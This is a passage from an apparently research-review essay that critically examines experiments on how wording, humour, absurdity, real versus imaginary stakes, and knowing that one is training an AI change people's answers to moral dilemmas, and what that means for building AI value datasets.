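There is better evidence about wording in general than about the word "game". In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) had 567 American online workers decide whether they or a stranger would get 50 cents of real money, with the other getting nothing. Everyone had to pass two questions showing that they understood the payoffs, which were the same in every version; only one word varied. Some people chose between "steal" and "don't steal", others between "give" and "don't give", and the remaining versions used "take", "demand", "donate" and "boost".

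When keeping the money was called "stealing", 29.5% of people let the stranger have it, compared with only 5.0% when letting the stranger have it was called "boosting" them. Each version had roughly 95 people, so these percentages represent about 28 people and five people. Most of the other words made little difference, and the results for "give" and "take" were statistically indistinguishable.

Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 other people how right or wrong each action was. The wider the gap between the ratings of the two options, the more often people in the first study had given up the money. The wording apparently affected people's choices by changing how moral each option seemed.

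The labels may have changed more than the frame. "Steal" implies that the 50 cents already belonged to the stranger, while "boost" implies that they didn't, so participants may have been responding to a slightly different situation and not just to an uglier word. Still, the experiment shows that changing a label can change people's choices, even when a small amount of real money depends on them. The labels on the buttons of a moral game can influence answers in the same way.

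Capraro and Vanzo also describe older work that comes closer to a test of labels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each decide whether to cooperate or to take advantage of the other. People cooperated more when the experimenter called it the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". But later researchers found that the effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, so that the second already knew what the first had done. This suggests that the name had mainly changed people's guesses about their partner, with "Wall Street" leading them to expect to be cheated.

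That explanation can't apply to a trolley problem, because there is no partner whose choice people need to predict. If the word "game" changes answers there, it must do so another way, perhaps by making the question seem less serious.

### Comedy before the dilemma

Experiments on humour offer some evidence about what happens when people take a dilemma less seriously. In the best-known one, *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2006), 79 people watched a five-minute video, either a comedy clip from *Saturday Night Live* or part of a documentary about a Spanish village. Immediately afterwards, they judged the footbridge and switch cases. In the footbridge case, 10 of the 41 people who had watched the comedy said pushing the man was appropriate, compared with 3 of the 38 who had watched the documentary.

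Valdesolo and DeSteno argue that the thought of pushing someone to his death normally sets off a bad feeling, which a good mood dampens. They expected no effect in the switch case, where the bad feeling is weaker, and found none. But 38 of 40 people in the documentary group already approved of switching, so the comedy could hardly have raised approval further.

The footbridge result is fragile. The increase was about 16 percentage points, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32. If one of the ten comedy viewers had answered differently, the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

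A good mood may not explain the effect either. *Divergent effects of different positive emotions on moral judgment* (Strohminger and colleagues, 2011) compared mirth with elevation, the warm feeling people get from seeing someone do something admirable. Both emotions are pleasant, but mirth made people more willing to accept breaking a moral rule, while elevation made them less willing. A much milder pleasure may have no effect. De la Viña and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) in which people who had a sweet drink made about the same moral judgments as people who had water.

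It seems to matter that something is funny, not just that it's nice. Brigaud and Blanc (2021), in *When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas*, attribute this to jokes signaling that the ordinary rules are off for the moment. Some of that permission may carry over to a question about killing. The same could be true of a cartoon or a game, so these experiments matter for playful data collection.

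To test whether the kind of joke mattered, Brigaud and Blanc had 136 female students read six jokes and then judge four dilemmas. Half read harmless jokes, and the rest read jokes about death, including one about a coroner who sees no need to take a dead man's pulse because nobody has found his head. Students in an earlier test had rated the two sets about equally funny, and both sets improved the participants' mood by similar amounts.

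The dark jokes made participants more willing to approve of a killing that would save their own life along with others', such as throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat. They had no significant effect when only other people would benefit, as in the footbridge case. Since the mood was the same in both groups, the content of the jokes must have mattered, at least in these cases. But the experiment had no group without jokes, so it can't show whether harmless jokes also had an effect. The researchers left out the 19 men who had taken part, citing known differences in how men and women react to dark humour.

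These findings don't show whether amused people care more about saving the larger group or less about harming the one person. *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2018) tested this for happiness, sadness and anger in six experiments with 727 people, using the four-version method. Happiness made people less sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for doing nothing. Sadness and anger had no significant effect.

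If amusement works like happiness in this respect, people make more utilitarian choices after a joke because they are less bothered by the rule against killing, not because they are more concerned with saving lives. An AI developer would then be wrong to read such answers as public support for maximising welfare. But amusement may not work like happiness, given that mirth and elevation had opposite effects.

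*Are Happier People Less Judgmental of Other People's Selfish Behaviors* (2013) reports that mood can affect judgments more ordinary than those about trolley problems. Participants judged selfish behaviour in economic games, and their verdicts depended heavily on how other people had behaved. Making some participants happier changed the strength of that dependence. These judgments are closer to the everyday fairness questions that an AI system might face, but this study also tested happiness rather than jokes.

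There is little research on humour and moral judgment. In 2021, Brigaud and Blanc could name only two earlier studies, the one with the comedy clip and the one comparing humour with elevation. I expect humour to have some effect on cases like the footbridge, but correcting a dataset by 16 points based on 79 people would be unwise.

### When the dilemma is the joke

People can find a moral dilemma funny even when it isn't presented as a joke. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, cite research in which about a third of participants found the trolley dilemma amusing and about two thirds found the footbridge dilemma amusing. If so, even a plain-text survey about the footbridge isn't a humor-free baseline, and many of the people who watched the Spanish documentary may have been amused by the dilemma when they answered.

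Körner and Deutsch wrote 38 dilemmas based on real events as an alternative. In one, the reader is the head of a French medical agency in 2007 and must decide whether to test a new definition of death for organ donors. The new definition would provide many more organs, but a few patients who might have been revived would die. The researchers compared these cases with standard trolley-type dilemmas in a German-speaking sample of 545 people and an American online sample of 244.

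Participants found the real cases less absurd than the trolley-type cases. On a seven-point scale, the German-speaking participants rated the absurdity of the real cases at 3.2 on average, against 4.7 for the trolley-type cases. The footbridge case scored 5.9. They also spent about 10% longer on each word of the real cases. The American participants found the real cases easier to take seriously (5.5 against 5.0), though the differences in their ratings were generally smaller than in the German-speaking group. Körner and Deutsch suggest that experienced online workers may have seen so many trolley cases that they no longer find them strange. That could also be true of the people who label data for AI companies.

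It is less clear whether the judgments also changed. Participants rated how appropriate the proposed action was, again out of seven. Real cases about killing some people to save others scored somewhat higher than trolley-type cases, at 4.0 against 3.5 in the first study and 4.7 against 4.2 in the second. But when the researchers compared all the types of dilemma together, the differences were not statistically significant in either study. The stories also differed in much more than realism. For example, a vote on organ donation poses a different choice from a footbridge dilemma.

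Across individual dilemmas, people did approve more of the proposed action when they found the dilemma more plausible (the correlation was 0.49 in the first study and 0.63 in the second). Körner and Deutsch describe this as more utilitarian judgment. However, the proposed action was the deontological option in 12 of their 38 real cases, so part of the pattern may be that people are readier to act when a plan sounds workable. One exception to the pattern was the case of killing a patient for organs, which the German-speaking participants found less absurd than most trolley-type dilemmas but approved of least.

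These correlations can't show that absurdity changes people's judgments, but Körner and Deutsch cite an earlier experiment that varied plausibility directly. People were less willing to break a moral rule when the options and their consequences were implausible. This makes sense in the footbridge dilemma, where a reader who doubts that one man's body could stop a trolley has a good reason not to push him.

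Absurdity and amusement therefore seem to have opposite effects on judgments, though the same cartoon can easily produce both. A player who laughs at the falling man may become more willing to push him, while one who thinks the set-up is nonsense may refuse. Körner and Deutsch advise researchers to stop using the footbridge dilemma. They note that many experimental manipulations change judgments only in that dilemma. Other researchers usually attribute this to its up-close violence, but it may have more to do with how unrealistic the dilemma is. The effect of the comedy clip may be an example.

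### The untested label

None of these researchers gave two groups the same dilemma in the same words and described it as a game, or drew it as a cartoon, for only one group. *Tracing Tomorrow* added a story and extra detail along with its pictures, and its makers avoided the word "game". The virtual footbridge changed the wording, the senses involved and the method of answering all at once. The comedy clip and the jokes came before dilemmas that were themselves presented seriously.

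Related studies don't settle whether a cartoon would make players more or less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. If it makes the five people on the track easier to picture, the virtual reality experiments suggest that more players will sacrifice the one. If it makes players laugh, the comedy experiments suggest the same, though amusement is a worse reason for that choice. If it makes the situation look ridiculous, the work on plausibility suggests that fewer players will sacrifice the one.

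## Do people choose differently when the consequences are real?

Replacing a cartoon with plain text doesn't make the consequences of a choice real. Several research groups have tested whether real consequences matter by giving some people a choice they believed was real and asking others to imagine the same choice.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

Most people seem to expect real stakes to make others kinder. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) told 88 people about an experiment in which participants could earn money by letting someone else suffer electric shocks. When asked whether participants would do more or less harm in the real situation than in an imagined one, 74% predicted less.

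The researchers then ran the experiment. Each participant met a supposed volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock in the chair where that person would sit. The participant then went to another room and received a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, they could spend up to £1 to protect the volunteer. Spending the full pound cancelled the shock, spending less weakened it, and spending nothing meant the strongest shock. After each decision, they watched a video of the volunteer's hand reacting, which they believed was live but the researchers had recorded earlier. At the end, a button multiplied the remaining money by a random number from one to ten, so someone who had spent nothing could leave with £200.

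The 20 people who did this kept £12.52 of their £20 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said how much they would keep. Their average was £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything.

However, the two groups faced different questions. The people in the laboratory made 20 decisions on a sliding scale, and on average they spent £7.48 to make the shocks milder. The readers made one decision and had no such compromise available. They could either spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it and let the other person be shocked. The average and spread of the readers' answers match what you would get if two of the 26 had kept the whole £20 and the other 24 had kept nothing. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from a missing option, as with the Moral Machine's preference for saving women.

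The two groups also differed in other ways. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, and the readers included more women (18 of 26, compared with 9 of 20), though adjusting for gender did not remove the gap. The researchers recruited the laboratory group for a study of "economic decisions", which may have made them think the task was about money. Disbelief in the shocks explains less, because the researchers left out four people who had serious doubts, and the 15 firmest believers among the rest still kept £11.75.

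A second study tested how much of the gap came from the thin description. It used three richer versions, all of them imaginary:

- 63 people read a longer description.
- 18 people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, imagining the money and the shocks.
- 15 people also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, so that only the money, the volunteer's shocks and the video were missing.

The amount people kept rose with each step, and the last group kept almost exactly as much as the people with real money (p = .91, meaning a difference this small could easily arise by chance). Because the groups were so small, the researchers could have missed a difference of about £3, but they were trying to explain a gap of £11. Much of that gap therefore seems to have come from how little information the first readers had, rather than from the lack of real consequences.

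Real consequences may still affect what people choose. The 15 people had no real money to tempt them, which should have made them more generous, but they also never saw anyone's hand jerk, which may have made them less so, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The steps also changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether the extra detail, the repeated decisions or the sliding scale accounts for most of the difference. Still, people who worked through the decision round by round gave much more realistic answers than people who read a paragraph, and a quick question in an app is closer to the paragraph.

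### A button and two cages

Someone deciding where a trolley should go has nothing to gain, so an experiment about greed may be a poor guide to trolley problems. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment that comes closer. Students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. One student left on seeing the set-up, and 192 made the choice. The machine delivered no shocks, whatever they did.

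Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 34% chose to let the shock hit the five mice, compared with 16% of the students in the laboratory. A gap this large would be unusual if people chose the same way in both versions (p = .017).

This result fits poorly with the dual-process theory, a popular explanation of trolley judgments in which emotional reactions lead people to refuse to harm the one and calmer reasoning leads them to save the five. Real mice should provoke more emotion than imaginary ones and so produce more refusals, but Bostyn and colleagues found fewer. They suggest that people misjudge their own inclinations because they have never faced such a choice, or that their answers to imaginary dilemmas are partly a way of looking virtuous.

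The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers gave the real version to one group of students and the imaginary version to a later group, instead of assigning students at random. The laboratory version also had a running timer and an experimenter in the background, so the two versions differed in more than their stakes. Pressing the button may also reflect a preference for action rather than concern for the greater number. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises the habit of labelling "do something" utilitarian and "do nothing" deontological. A student facing the button and timer may feel more pressure to act than a student reading about them.

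It is also unclear how real the choice felt. On average, the students said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) suspect that Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiments, which also used fake shocks, had made the students wary. But the students were asked after the timer had run out and nothing had happened, so hindsight may have inflated their doubts. Only 12 said they had been completely certain that no shock would come, and leaving them out did not change the results. Most students also reported feeling very uncomfortable. Perhaps they thought the choice might well be real, in which case the experiment may understate the effect of stakes that people fully believe in.

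### Do imaginary answers predict real ones?

The overall shift from 34% to 16% drew less debate than another finding from the same experiment. Before facing the mice, the students had rated how appropriate the utilitarian option was in ten imaginary dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues reported that these ratings predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice, but not what students did about mice that seemed real. If so, the ratings lack predictive validity for real choices, and correcting the totals would not fix that.

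The researchers used an odds ratio to measure how well students' ratings predicted whether they pressed the button. A ratio of 1 means that students who rated utilitarian options as more appropriate were no more likely than others to press the button, and a higher ratio means they were more likely to. The published test statistics imply a range of plausible values for each ratio.

| Version | Students | Odds ratio | Plausible range (95%) | p-value |
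|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary mice | 83 | 2.14 | 1.1 to 4.3 | .030 |
| Apparently real mice | 192 | 1.35 | 0.7 to 2.7 | .406 |

Only the first ratio is statistically significant by the usual standard. But the two ranges overlap heavily, and the second range includes 2.14, so the true association could have been just as strong for the real mice as for the imaginary ones.

Evans and Brandt (2019) objected in a published commentary that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ significantly. That requires testing the difference directly. They ran that test and found no significant difference (p = .32). They also calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the data fitted the hypothesis of no difference about 3.5 times better than the alternative they compared it with. They call this moderate evidence. However, they noted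 that the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it may have been too small.

In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the original experiment could not settle whether prediction was weaker for the real mice. They favor the explanation that it was too small, and they object to combining the two groups. Suppose a company finds that a new cancer drug doesn't work, then combines its data with data from a few patients who had successful radiotherapy. The combined data might show that treatment helps, with no significant difference between the treatments, but nobody should conclude that the drug works. They also point out that the Bayes factor tested a difference of exactly zero. In their own calculation, weaker prediction for the real mice was only about 1.5 times as credible as no difference, which they agree does not settle the question.

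They are more confident about the real mice taken alone, and say that this part of the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one for imaginary mice. The ranges in the table suggest that the chance was only a little more than half, because the margin of error is so wide. It is wide partly because only about 30 of the 192 students let the shock hit the five mice, and a test of prediction depends on how those 30 differed from everyone else. If the students had split evenly, the same number of people would have provided much more information.

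Timing may also help explain why answers to the dilemmas predicted the imagined choice better than the real one. Some students imagined the mice after completing the ten dilemmas, and the description reminded them of those dilemmas. The others faced the cages one or two weeks later. People may want to stay consistent with answers they have just given, so some of the stronger prediction could come from the shorter gap rather than from both choices being imaginary.

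In another commentary, Plunkett and Greene (2019) question how the researchers scored the dilemmas. For each dilemma, students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one and how appropriate it was not to. Because the mouse experiment made students choose between two options, Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. This score predicted the real choice somewhat better (odds ratio 1.56), but the result was still not statistically significant (p = .077). The Bayes factor was 0.95, meaning the data were about equally consistent with the score predicting the choice and with it not doing so.

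Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction loses information, because a student who found both options appropriate gets the same score as one who found both appalling. This is a reasonable objection to using the score to describe a person, but it is weaker when the aim is to predict a choice between the two options. The larger problem is that the conclusion depends on the scoring method. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas seem useless under one method and slightly helpful under another, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

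Plunkett and Greene also argue that prediction is the wrong test for trolley problems. Psychologists use them, like optical illusions, to expose mental processes that nearly everyone shares, and an illusion can do that without measuring how good a person's eyesight is. This is a good defence of trolley problems in psychology, but it doesn't help someone building a value dataset, who wants the answers rather than the process behind them.

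Students' answers to imaginary dilemmas did predict how they experienced the real one, even though the answers were a poor guide to what they would do. Among students who pressed the button, those who had favoured utilitarian options pressed it sooner. Students with these preferences also had fewer doubts about their decision, whether or not they pressed the button, and felt less uncomfortable making it.

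### Shocks to people and bonuses for strangers

The later shock studies with human volunteers avoided some of these problems. They had far more participants than the mouse experiment. They also delivered the shocks, to volunteers who were working with the researchers, so participants had less reason to suspect a trick. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a moderate link between imaginary answers and real choices in these studies, while Bostyn, writing for a general audience, calls it "only very modest". With even a modest link, the claim that imaginary dilemmas predict nothing about behaviour no longer seems right.

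Neither physical distance from the people who might receive the shock nor those people's gender had a significant effect on participants' choices.

Each participant made the choice twice, the second time after watching the first shocks take effect. About a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Bostyn adds that people's first choices did not predict their second. That can be true even though two thirds of people repeated their choice, if one option was much more popular. For example, if 80% of people redirected the shock in each round and each person's two choices were unrelated, about 32% would still switch, and the rest would repeat their choice by chance.

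This complicates testing imaginary answers against real behaviour. If a person's first real choice doesn't predict their second, we can't fairly expect an imaginary answer given two weeks earlier to do much better. The circumstances had changed by the second choice, though, because someone had already been hurt. One participant said they had deliberately done the opposite of what they did before. A person who shocks the pair in one round and the single volunteer in the next may be following a stable principle of fairness, but a dataset with one answer per dilemma would record this as inconsistency or miss it altogether.

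Dickinson tested whether hypothetical judgments predict real choices, over a much longer period and with much smaller harms. The 301 participants had judged six imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new scenarios, bags of money lay on the tracks, each standing for another participant's $1 bonus, and participants decided in 15 scenarios whether to pull a lever. The researcher would later draw a scenario and a group of participants at random and carry out one person's decision. That person's own bonus was safe, so nobody could profit from a choice. The choices were consequential but had low pivotality, because each had only a small chance of being carried out.

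Earlier answers predicted some of the new choices. The clearest result was that people who had always minimised deaths in the imaginary cases were about 13 percentage points more likely to always minimise lost bonuses (one-sided p = .003). Earlier answers also predicted who would do nothing when pulling the lever would have saved more bonuses than it cost (p = .035), but only about 14 people ever did this.

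The clearest result is partly due to easy scenarios. Half of the scenarios it covers had an empty track, so participants could save everyone's bonus by sending the trolley down it. Choosing correctly in these takes attention more than moral conviction. In the six scenarios where somebody had to lose money, the advantage shrank to about 7 points and was no longer significant by the usual standard (p = .058). Choices were again lopsided, with about 87% of people choosing the smaller loss in all six.

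Participants in both studies took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Those who scored higher were less likely to be consistently utilitarian about imaginary deaths but more likely to be consistently utilitarian about real dollars. The same trait can therefore have opposite effects in dilemmas that look similar, though it is impossible to tell whether the real stakes or the switch from lives to dollars caused the reversal.

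Dickinson's experiment also can't show whether real stakes change the overall share of utilitarian choices, because nobody answered a hypothetical version of the $1 dilemmas. Comparing how many people would sacrifice a life with how many would sacrifice a dollar wouldn't settle the question, since the two harms differ in size as well as in whether they are real. Bostyn and colleagues published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025, and Dickinson describes the results of work with mice as mixed.

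### Which way do real stakes push?

Colman, Gold and Pulford report an earlier experiment of their own in which people were less utilitarian when the harm was real. Participants could click a switch on a computer so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, would lose a meal. Some knew that their decision would affect a real donation, while others only imagined it. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* adds that participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children.

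The table sets this experiment beside the other two that compared real and imaginary versions of the same choice.

| Experiment | Could the decider gain? | What the figures show | Imaginary | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Yes, up to £200 | Money kept, out of £20 | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Bostyn and colleagues, mice | No | Sent the harm to the one | 66% | 84% |
| Colman and colleagues, British participants | No | Sent the harm to the one | 91% | 80% |
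| Colman and colleagues, Chinese participants | No | Sent the harm to the one | 73% | 49% |

The most obvious difference between the first experiment and the rest is that it involved self-interest. Giving up imaginary money costs nothing, but when participants could really profit from someone else's pain, they were far more selfish than they, or the 88 people asked to predict the result, would have said. This is a good reason to distrust answers to hypothetical questions about honesty, generosity or anything else that requires a personal sacrifice. It is weak evidence about questions in which the person has nothing to gain, such as whom a car should hit.

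When participants' own interests are not at stake, the results are mixed. People were more willing to redirect a shock when the mice were real than when they were imaginary, but less willing to redirect the loss of a meal when the children were real. Bostyn and Roets point out that a shock inflicts harm, whereas a lost meal takes away a benefit the experiment had provided, and that all the children were better off because of the study, whatever participants did. They also note that the mice were in the same room as the participants, while the children were on another continent and would feel the effect weeks later. Colman, Gold and Pulford stress that one experiment involved animals and the other people, and cite evidence that people redistribute pain differently from money.

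Any of these differences might matter, but none obviously explains why the effect reverses. Colman and colleagues note that people in a calm state overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be, so students reading about the mice may have expected pressing the button to feel worse than it did. The children's photographs could have had the opposite effect, by making it harder to take a meal from a particular child once the loss was real. But nobody has tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

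The choice of comparison can also reverse the apparent effect of real stakes. In one of the orphanage studies, people were less willing to sacrifice the one in a real decision about meals than in an imaginary decision about the same meals. But the Covid-19 paper reports that more people acted in the real decision than said they would act in a standard trolley problem, which on its own would suggest that real stakes make people more willing. The matched comparison is more reliable because the trolley problem also involves railway workers instead of children and lives instead of meals.

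Most of these experiments recorded what people did or said they would do, whereas value datasets usually ask what is right. Some evidence suggests that real stakes also affect moral judgments. Gold and colleagues used an imaginary game show whose contestants could lose their winnings, and also staged a version in a laboratory with real quiz participants. Observers judged the real decisions differently from the imaginary ones. In another version of the orphanage experiment, participants could save the five children by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge case. More people called it permissible to click a switch than to drag the photograph, but the proportions who actually did so did not differ significantly. People's judgments of what was right were still related to what they did. The gap between judgment and action therefore depends on the case,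 as does the gap between imaginary and real choices.

A correction factor for imaginary stakes measured in one country might work in another if the task stays the same. In the orphanage experiment, real stakes reduced the share who clicked by 11 percentage points among British participants and 24 among Chinese participants. The two effects are similar when expressed as odds, the number of people who clicked for each person who didn't. The odds fell from about 10 to about 4 in the British group and from about 2.7 to just under 1 in the Chinese group. In both groups, that is roughly two fifths of their level when the stakes were imaginary.

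There is no sign of a correction that works across tasks. Among the students with the mice, real stakes multiplied the odds by about 2.7, a rise of 18 percentage points. Among the Chinese participants, the figure was 73% when the stakes were imaginary and only 49% when they were real. Adding 18 points to their imaginary answers would have given an estimate of 91%.

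## Do people answer differently when told that they are training an AI?

In the experiments with mice, meals and bonuses, choices had immediate consequences. Answers in a value dataset can also have real consequences, but these come later, through an AI trained on them, and the people answering may not know about them. Researchers have tested what changes when people know, mostly with two simple tasks about money.

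In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split the money, and the other has to accept the split. "Game" is economists' jargon here and doesn't mean that the tasks are playful.

### Turning down money to teach a machine

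In the ultimatum game, people often reject very low offers, even though rejecting an offer leaves them with nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject low offers more often when an AI is learning from their choices. In the first experiment, 213 online participants each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Their share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair.

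At the start, 110 randomly chosen people learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, they also saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 people were told nothing about training.

The trainers rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but the two groups responded similarly to fair ones. Treiman and colleagues chart the acceptance rates without giving the numbers, but their test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers. Both groups treated proposals from an AI much like proposals from other people, so the trainers weren't just rejecting unfair offers because they came from an AI.

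The trainers may have rejected low offers for their own later gain, since rejections could teach the AI to make better offers and the later session promised bonuses three times as large. To test this, a second experiment had 127 people train an AI they would face themselves and 107 train one that only other participants would face, with another 101 people in a control group. Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Personal gain therefore can't be the whole explanation.

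Concern for the people who will face the AI may not be the whole explanation either. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes another version in which trainers learned that nobody in the study would face the AI, and the results were again similar. Perhaps these trainers assumed that someone outside the study would use it. The webcam icon could also be a cause, because a picture of a camera can make people feel watched. Only the trainers saw the icon, so the 2023 experiments can't separate its effect from that of knowing about the training.

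Rejecting unfair offers also cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less principled with more money at stake. This is a minor problem for a moral app, since most answers there cost the player nothing.

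### Habit, intuition or principle

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited people to repeat the task and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that it had become a habit.

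There are other explanations. People may want to stay consistent with their earlier choices. Or a session of rejecting bad offers may have convinced them not to accept them, which would be a change of mind rather than a habit. In any case, a person who has already trained an AI may no longer answer like a newcomer, which matters to collectors who repeatedly hire the same annotators.

The three researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. One of them, Wouter Kool, told WashU that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and could simply be following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

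A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), examined whether trainers act on intuition or think strategically. Participants again responded to offers, but this time the AI was learning to respond as they did. In a later session, they or other participants would make proposals to the AI.

This reverses the incentive for people who will face the AI themselves. Suppose someone offers you $2 out of $10. If you accept, you earn $2 now and teach the AI to accept such offers, so you can keep $8 when you later make the same offer to it. If you reject, you earn nothing and teach the AI to reject your low offers. A player who cares only about money should accept. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues concluded that the participants were relying more on intuition.

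The design gives good evidence against the investment explanation, because rejecting unfair offers could no longer pay off later, but much weaker evidence that people rejected them intuitively. Someone could think carefully, see that accepting pays twice, and still decide that they don't want to teach a machine to accept unfair offers. Calling that decision intuitive assumes that people who deliberate care only about money.

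*Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015) provides some independent support for the link with intuition, because it found that people who tend to check their first impulse accept more unfair offers. But this difference between people doesn't explain why a particular person rejects an offer while training an AI. A better test would randomly assign some trainers to wait before answering, or to explain what each response would teach the AI.

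### One teacher or a hundred

Everyone who trained an AI in these experiments could believe that their choices affected it, but most contributors to a value dataset have very little influence. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tested whether having so little influence changes how people behave.

Students in Frankfurt took part in an online experiment in pairs. After both had earned points through tedious tasks, one of them, the dictator, made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points worth real money. One option was typically better for the dictator, and the other was often better for the other person. An algorithm then used these choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and its prediction decided what both people earned in that round. This was about half of their earnings from the game.

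All 127 dictators knew that they were training an algorithm. They supplied different shares of its training data, from as little as 1% to all of it. The table includes only rounds in which the two people's interests conflicted.

| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Whom its decision affected | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| This dictator's only | Their own pair | 34 | 66.0% |
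| This dictator's only | Another pair | 30 | 68.5% |
| This dictator's and one other's | Both pairs | 34 | 80.1% |
| This dictator's and 99 others' | Their own pair | 29 | 80.3% |

Dictators who supplied 1% of the data were about 14 percentage points more selfish than those who supplied all of it (p = .019). Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 26 points. The journal version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025, *European Economic Review*), adds that the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions.

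The versions differed in pivotality only in the last round. In every version, one of the first 30 choices, drawn at random, also directly determined part of the pair's earnings. A selfish choice could therefore cost the receiver just as much when 99 other people were training the algorithm. Having less influence over the algorithm seems to have made dictators feel less responsible even for harm that was entirely up to them.

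Sharing the training with one person also had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. If that holds in larger experiments, people feel less responsible as soon as anyone else is involved, and adding more people makes little further difference. The answers in a dataset with a million contributors might then be no more selfish than those in a dataset with a hundred.

The second row of the table counts against another possible explanation, which is that dictators who supply 1% of the data take more in the earlier rounds to make up for having almost no influence on their own payment in the last round. The dictators in the second row had no influence on their own last payment either, but they were barely more selfish than those in the first row. Responsibility for another pair may have made them more generous and hidden an effect of money, but the same researchers' companion study makes this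 less likely.

Klockmann and colleagues also asked the dictators in all but the first version to guess what the algorithm would choose in several cases. Dictators who expected more selfish choices from it made more selfish choices themselves. The researchers say this was true only when the dictators' own choices mattered for others, but the evidence for that restriction is weak. Each extra selfish choice that dictators expected went with an increase in their own selfishness of about 5 percentage points when they supplied 1% of the data and about 8 when they supplied half. Only the second link was statistically significant, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between 5 and 8 could easily be chance.

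### When the dictator might become the receiver

The companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), tested whether people behave better when they know that their choices will affect future participants. Each algorithm learned from a single dictator. In one version, the dictators knew that their algorithm would later decide for another pair as well as their own. They were not significantly less selfish than dictators whose algorithm affected only their own pair. Giving them a share of the future pair's earnings made no significant difference either.

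Dictators changed their behaviour when they might end up in the receiver's position. In two further versions, there was a 50% chance that the dictator and receiver would swap the payments the algorithm had set for them. Selfish choices became less common, although they still brought the dictator the most money on average. They became rarer still when the algorithm would also decide for a future pair. The journal version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), likewise concludes that awareness of future effects made people more generous only when they ran a risk themselves.

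Some of this generosity may be self-interested, since an equal split protects a person who could receive either share. But someone judging whether a hospital's software should favour younger patients may never be subject to its decisions. For questions like that, these results suggest that telling people "your answers will affect others" won't change their answers much by itself.

### How both results can hold

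Treiman and colleagues found that training an AI made people fairer, while Klockmann and colleagues found that many trainers behaved selfishly. These results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Treiman's control group didn't know about the training, whereas all of Klockmann's dictators did. So people may be fairer when they know that their choices train an AI, and feeling like one of many contributors may weaken that effect.

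In both series, once people knew that they were training an AI, it made little difference whom the AI would affect. Treiman's trainers rejected unfair offers at similar rates whether they or others would face the AI, and Klockmann's dictators were about equally selfish whether the algorithm decided for their own pair or another.

But fairness meant different things in the two games. Treiman's trainers refused to let someone take advantage of them, and rejecting a $2 offer also cost the proposer $8. In the dictator game, a fair person gives up money so that someone else can have more. The same person could easily reject every low offer and make every selfish choice, so it would be a mistake to subtract one effect from the other to predict how people will behave in an app.

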